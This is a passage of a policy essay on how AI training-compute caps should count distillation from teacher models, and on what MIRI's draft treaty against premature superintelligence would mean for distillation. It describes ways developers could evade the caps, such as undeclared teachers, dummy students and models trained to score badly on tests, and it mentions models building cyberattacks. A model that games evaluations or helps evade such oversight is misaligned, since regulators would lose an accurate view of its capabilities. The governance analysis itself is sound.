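A developer can also lie about its teacher, or buy transcripts without knowing which model wrote them. If two competitors trained the same student, an honest one would report the teacher's 10²⁶ FLOP and a dishonest one would report only 7 × 10²³. Developers gain more by lying under full attribution than under any narrower rule, because the teacher's training is by far the largest part of the total.

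Every compute rule relies partly on developers' declarations, which regulators have ways to check. Casper and colleagues would require itemised reports that auditors could examine. Aguirre would start with good-faith estimates and eventually attach a cryptographic record of total compute to every model output. A teacher's trajectories would then include its compute total. Chips could also certify which data a training run used, but that would not show who wrote the data, and anyone could copy the text without its compute record.

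Erben and colleagues suggest another check. Since more training compute usually improves performance, a regulator can estimate a model's compute from its test scores and investigate models that do far better than their declared totals predict. An undeclared teacher could explain such a result, but so could better data or a better training method. A high score could therefore justify an inspection, but it would not prove that the developer had lied.

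### Tiny students and the missing conversion

Full attribution gives its strangest results for the smallest students. A half-billion-parameter agent that can barely search Wikipedia would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model if it had learned from the running example's teacher. Under Aguirre's high cap, this would do limited harm, because the agent would remain legal and its developer could still avoid strict liability by showing that it was weak or narrow. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would ban it, although a model of the same size trained without a teacher, perhaps with similar skill, would be legal. A lawmaker could exempt students below a certain size, but the limit would have to be very low, because even a small model can learn a great deal, as VibeThinker-3B did in mathematics.

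A fairer rule would base the compute counted toward the student's total on how much the student gained from the teacher, but Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate this. They say that even if every company opened its records, it would be exceptionally hard to tell how much a teacher's training had improved the data it produced, let alone convert the student's gain into FLOP.

Full attribution avoids the conversion because it depends only on which models contributed and how much compute their training took. But its margin of error is very wide, a factor of 140 in the running example.

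One way to narrow the range is to count the compute the student would have needed to reach the same performance without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos use a similar idea, which they call adjusted compute. Busbridge and colleagues' results suggest that such a figure exists for pre-training, since a model of the same size can always match a distilled one with enough ordinary training. If distillation had saved the student 60%, its adjusted total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a tenfold saving, it would be 7.2 × 10²⁴. Both are over a 10²⁴ cap but far below the total when all of the teacher's training is counted. Nobody has fitted a formula for adjusted compute for agentic skill, and it is unclear from the s1 and LIMO experiments how much of a student's gain comes from the teacher, so a legal rule based on adjusted compute would be premature.

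### Sharing the charge, or counting only the largest model

A regulator could divide the teacher's training compute among its students. With 1,000 students, each would be charged 10²³ FLOP of it, and the student in the running example would have a total of 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. But nobody knows at the start how many students a teacher will have, so the first student would be charged the full 10²⁶ FLOP and would become legal only later, as more students were trained.

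Developers could easily abuse this. Under a 10²⁴ cap, the student would be legal as soon as the teacher had 361 students. A developer could reach that number by fine-tuning 360 copies of an existing 8B model on the same trajectories, which would cost about $290,000 at DeepSeek's price for compute. Using smaller models for the copies would cost less.

Dividing the teacher's training compute by the amount of text would be harder to manipulate but no more accurate. If a teacher wrote 10 trillion tokens in its lifetime, a student trained on 10 billion of them would again be assigned 10²³ FLOP. A student trained on a thousand excellent examples, like s1, would be assigned almost none.

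Another option is to count only the largest model. Erben and colleagues recommend this when a developer builds a new model from the weights of several existing ones, because adding their totals would overstate the new model's compute. The same reasoning applies to distillation, although they do not propose the rule for it. DeepSeek's R1 and its 32B student each had roughly 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and probably learned many of the same things. Adding the two nearly doubles the student's total, while counting only the larger leaves it at 3.5 × 10²⁴.

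The larger-model rule also makes chains of distillation easier to assess, because a regulator only has to find the largest ancestor. But it undercounts repeated self-distillation. Ten rounds of 2 × 10²³ FLOP each would count as 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as one round.

### Testing the model instead

Some critics would rely less on counting compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. She recommends an index that combines several measures of performance, and thresholds that move as models improve. Two equally skilled models would get the same result on a capability test, whether their skill came from a teacher, better data or a large training run, so nobody would need to find the teacher.

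According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 took a similar approach, covering models that developers could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The legislature later replaced that test with fixed amounts of compute and money.

Erben and colleagues list the drawbacks of testing models. Scores change with the wording of questions, most tests cover narrow skills, and a developer can train a model to score badly. Testing also comes too late for a cap, which is meant to stop a training run before it starts. And a model that passes can improve soon afterwards, as s1's base model did.

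Epoch AI suggests regulating whole organisations as another alternative. A company with a hidden teacher model would have regulatory duties because of that teacher, whatever its students' training compute totals. This would not cover a separate company that bought or copied the teacher's outputs.

### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the running example under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. The shared charge assumes 1,000 students.

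| Rule | Student's total (FLOP) | Legal? | Wrongly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No student on its teacher's account | All skill gained from a teacher |
| Plus generation compute | 7.22 × 10²³ | Yes | Developers who generate a lot of text and discard most of it | Skill from a small set of good examples |
| Plus the teacher's full training | 1.007 × 10²⁶ | No | Weak students, and models that read a teacher's text by accident | Undeclared teachers |
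| Teacher's training shared among students | 8.2 × 10²³ | Yes | The first few students of a new teacher | Students of popular teachers, or of teachers with many dummy students |
| Larger of the two models | 10²⁶ | No | Weak students of large teachers | Long chains of models below the cap, and undeclared teachers |
| A cap ten times lower for distilled models | 7.2 × 10²³, against 10²³ | No | Students that gained little from a teacher | Very small students of very strong teachers |
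| Capability test | None | Depends on the score | Capable models that never had a teacher | Hidden skills, and models not yet trained |

Counting generation compute would also ban the student if the teacher had written or scored all of the student's pre-training text. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

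The full charge and the larger-model rule would both ban most students of above-cap teachers, because the teacher's compute alone exceeds the cap. A law could therefore prohibit deliberate training on the outputs of any above-cap model without calculating the student's total. This would exempt developers who trained on such outputs by accident, and regulators would not have to trace smaller ancestors. They would still have to identify the teacher, and they would need a separate limit on chains of models below the cap. The ban would also cover students that had learned very little from their teachers.

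## The MIRI draft treaty and the supply of above-cap teachers

A cap on training compute applies to teachers as well as students, so once it takes effect, nobody may train a new model above it. Developers who want a strong teacher must then use existing models, find a project the cap does not cover, or use something other than a larger model. MIRI's technical governance team has written the most detailed proposal for a low cap.

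### The agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A technical body under their control would coordinate inspections and adjust the treaty's limits. Any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be housed in a monitored facility.

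| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer declares the run, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, keeps the same numbers.

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a draft treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have banned developing, possessing or using any model above the cap, including existing ones, so it would have outlawed the strongest teachers. MIRI's draft lets people keep using every model that predates the agreement.

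MIRI's team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model exists. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. The team therefore chose a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below the compute used for DeepSeek's models. Training a model at that threshold would cost about a million dollars. The team calls it a gamble that this is too little compute to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available before the agreement. Distillation makes the assumption about data quality riskier, because models trained before the agreement can keep generating better training data after it takes effect.

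### What the draft would mean for distillation

Scher and colleagues do not mention distillation or synthetic data by name, but their definitions largely determine what a distiller could do. They define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. A student's compute count therefore includes its own training but not the teacher's training or the compute the teacher uses to generate data. The 8B student in the running example would count as 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and would be legal if the inspectors approved it.

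Fine-tuning an existing 8B model on the same trajectories would take 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and need no approval. An 8B model could train on about 200 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, nearly 50 times as many as in one pass through the data DeepSeek used to train R1's students.

Above 10²² FLOP, the coalition would have more control. Developers could use only methods on an approved list, and the draft's definition of methods includes "data generation", so the technical body could leave distillation off the list. MIRI expects the list to allow algorithms that existed before the agreement, which suggests that today's forms of distillation would stay legal. Developers would also have to give inspectors access to all of their training data, including the trajectories, though inspectors could not always tell which model had produced them.

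The draft also restricts research that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models or dramatically cut the compute needed to train them, which could include work on much more efficient distillation. The technical body could test any model from a declared run and propose lower limits if the results were worrying, so an unexpectedly capable student might lead to a lower cap for everyone.

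### Models trained before the cap

The strongest teachers would be the models that developers had already trained. Scher and colleagues put the number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, and MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies have since trained much stronger models.

Some of these models are available only as hosted services, which usually return text without probabilities. They run in large data centres of the kind the agreement would monitor, so the coalition could restrict who uses them and for what. The draft does not do this, because one of its aims is to preserve access to current AI. Such a restriction would also be hard to enforce, because an agent produces the same kind of text whether it is fixing bugs for a customer or to teach a student model. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody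 is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing something dangerous.

Open-weight models are harder to control. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Anyone with such a model and enough chips to run it could use it as a teacher indefinitely, including to score a student's own attempts.

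The draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, so old teachers could still improve. That much compute is enough for all the RL that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1. It would probably add less to a current model, since developers have already given most of these models extensive RL. A final text would have to make clear whether successive training runs on one model share a single allowance.

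### Saved transcripts and public datasets

Within the tasks it covers, a good set of saved trajectories can be almost as useful for training a student model as access to the model that generated it. The students in s1.1 and SWE-smith learned from small sets of this kind, and the companies accused of copying Claude have gathered far larger ones.

Text saved from a model becomes outdated faster than the model does. Worked solutions in mathematics stay correct, but recordings of software tasks show the tools and code libraries in use when they were made. Recordings also can't provide new tasks or help with a student model's mistakes. Developers can replace outdated recordings as long as an old model is still running. If a treaty shut the old models down, the saved text would become less useful for training each year, most quickly for training agents.

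The draft does little to control saved model outputs. Storing text takes no AI chips, so chip monitoring would not reveal it, and the draft does not prohibit owning or sharing a model's outputs. Inspectors would see the text only when someone declared a training run above 10²² FLOP. A treaty could forbid publishing new collections, but it could not recall the copies people already have.

### Exempt projects and countries outside the agreement

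No project above the cap would be legal at first, but the technical body could authorise some for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medicine. A medical model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might become the best teacher in its field, and later exemptions could produce better ones. These projects would need the coalition's permission, so the coalition would have full control over them. The draft sets no condition on using the models' outputs to train other models, though the technical body could add one to each authorisation.

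A project in a country outside the agreement would be harder to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Until then, its models would be worse teachers than the old American and Chinese ones. After that, they could become the best available and keep improving for as long as the project continued.

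The coalition would try to prevent this by refusing to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that had not joined. MIRI argues in a separate post that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing can deter and detect such projects. The draft also permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against projects that aim at superintelligence.

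All of these measures are meant to stop the training run. If a run succeeded anyway, the resulting model's outputs could reach student models inside the coalition as ordinary text, as Claude's outputs appear to have reached Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could bar outsiders from using its members' models, but they propose no measure to keep outsiders' text out.

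### More inference in place of a larger teacher

A developer could also give a model trained under the cap far more compute for each answer. If Ord is right that 10,000 times as much inference compute can substitute for 1,000 times as much training compute, developers could make their own strong teachers without exceeding the cap.

Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow on a MIRI research programme writing in a personal capacity, found a slightly better exchange rate between tokens and training compute than Ord did, but also an upper limit. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. A tenfold saving in training compute therefore required about 14 times as many tokens. Ord's figures imply about 22 times as many, and Ruiloba Portilla's own summary gives 25.

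The price alone would not deter a developer. Suppose a capped model with 17 billion active parameters replaces the running example's teacher, which had 100 times as much training compute. If each factor of ten costs 14 times as many tokens, the capped model must write about 200 times as much text, or 2 trillion tokens:

2 × (17 billion) × (2 trillion) ≈ 6.8 × 10²² FLOP

This is 34 times what the original teacher used, but less than a tenth of the cap, and the draft doesn't count generation anyway.

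The upper limit is a bigger obstacle, and it appeared in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day. By his figures, gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and would be legal under the cap, while gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ and would not. The larger model scored higher on every test at every token budget.

On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On τ²-bench, where an agent uses tools to serve customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that larger models make better use of inference on harder and longer tasks. However, each comparison rests on only two settings per model, and the τ²-bench result is a reason for caution in applying the conclusion to agents.

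A good argument against this view is that his data come from ordinary benchmark runs and, as he acknowledges, leave out repeated sampling and filtering, the usual way developers make training data. A capped model that solves a task once in 50 attempts is a poor assistant, but if its answers can be checked reliably, it can still supply a correct solution to every student model. On most of the tests, the number of tokens models can use before their performance levels off has also grown over time.

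MIRI's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) argues that whether a model can do a task at all matters more than how many tokens it needs, citing an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A reader objected that inference costs do matter for the most demanding commercial tasks. These costs should matter less for a teacher model, because the developer pays once for an example that many students can use.

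Heavy inference fails when a capped model never completes a kind of task, because more attempts produce no successful runs to learn from. On problems with checkable answers, inference can probably replace a teacher trained with about ten times the capped model's compute. The evidence does not support the claim that it can replace a teacher trained with 100 or 1,000 times as much, least of all on long tasks that the capped model cannot finish.

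A treaty could do little about this source without restricting ordinary use. The agreement would let existing and newly approved models run on monitored chips, and a limit on the text these models generate would also affect their customers.

### Human experts

People taught models before other models could, and they are still better than any model at some tasks. They also learn new tools and correct unfamiliar mistakes, so their teaching does not become outdated. But they write slowly. Someone who writes 1,000 words an hour, or about 1,300 tokens, would need about two working years to write as much as s1's thousand examples contain. A small company could pay for that. Writing the running example's 10 billion tokens of trajectories would take about 3,800 working years.

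Experts can therefore write a small, excellent dataset in place of a model, but not a large one. They can contribute more by designing tasks and checks, as in SWE-smith, where 20 hours of human work led to 50,137 tasks. The draft treaty would not stop a programmer or a doctor from writing solutions for a student model to learn from, but it would cover AI researchers who developed a better way to train general-purpose models on those solutions.

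### The ceiling

If no new teacher can exceed the best one from before the cap, imitation has an upper limit. Suppose each round of distillation closes a share s of the gap between student and teacher. After n rounds, the remaining gap is

gapₙ = (1 − s)ⁿ × gap₀

SWE-smith's 32B student started at 6.8%, and one round of distillation raised it to 40.2%, closing 65% of the gap to its teacher's 58.2%. If each further round closed 65% of the remaining gap, the student would reach 51.9% and then 56.0%, approaching the teacher's score without passing it. In practice, gains from a fixed teacher have usually ended sooner. The student's size also sets a limit, which can be below the teacher's level, especially for factual knowledge.

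Skills that existing above-cap teachers already have could spread quickly to weaker models. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* states that training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one can reproduce most or all of the stronger model's performance with little compute, and that copying a skill learned through RL takes far less compute than the RL did. A cap that leaves old teachers running would therefore probably hold back the best models much more than ordinary ones.

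The ceiling applies only to imitation, and students sometimes beat their teachers. DeepSeek's V3-Base, trained on filtered answers from a checkpoint, beat that checkpoint on AIME because the filtering added information that the answers alone did not contain. RL also adds information, as can human corrections, better pre-training data or several teachers with different strengths. Self-distillation with a reliable check can also take a model past the ceiling, at least for a few rounds. MIRI's research restrictions would block some of these routes, but not RL with approved methods. The ceiling is therefore weakest in mathematics and programming, where results are easier to check, and strongest in work whose success is hard to judge.

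Recent progress in small models shows how much progress might be lost without a teacher. The *Catch-Up* post estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of 3 for pre-training alone. The author's overall guess is a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. A critic pointed out that the post's estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000, and far higher with one more model included, but agreed that 3 was too low.

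If training efficiency improves 20-fold a year, a model trained at the cap would match a current 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model after twelve months. But that rate includes gains that small models got from new large ones. Another reader argued that if low-compute distillation explains much of the trend, the consequences for regulation are less serious, because each efficient small model then depends on an earlier, much larger training run. Nobody has separated the gains due to distillation from other efficiency gains, partly because companies often do not disclose whether they distilled a model.

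The post's own example involves both efficiency gains and distillation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would be legal under the cap, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model released seven and a half months earlier and trained with about ten times as much compute. The two base models performed nearly equally, so better data and design had cut the compute needed about tenfold before any post-training. The finished model pulled ahead after Alibaba distilled it from two flagship models that would both exceed the cap. If the treaty had taken effect between the two releases, Alibaba could not have trained those flagships. It could still have built an efficient base model with its existing methods, but it would have had to use older models as teachers.

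The height of the ceiling depends on when the agreement begins. MIRI imagined a start one to two years after November 2025, and every stronger model released before then would become a permanent teacher. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much towards superintelligence just by being run. If the last models before the cap could do AI research on their own, distillation could spread that ability to many small students. MIRI notes that this would make the restrictions on research harder to verify, and the ceiling depends in large part on those restrictions. Scher and colleagues say that governments would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.
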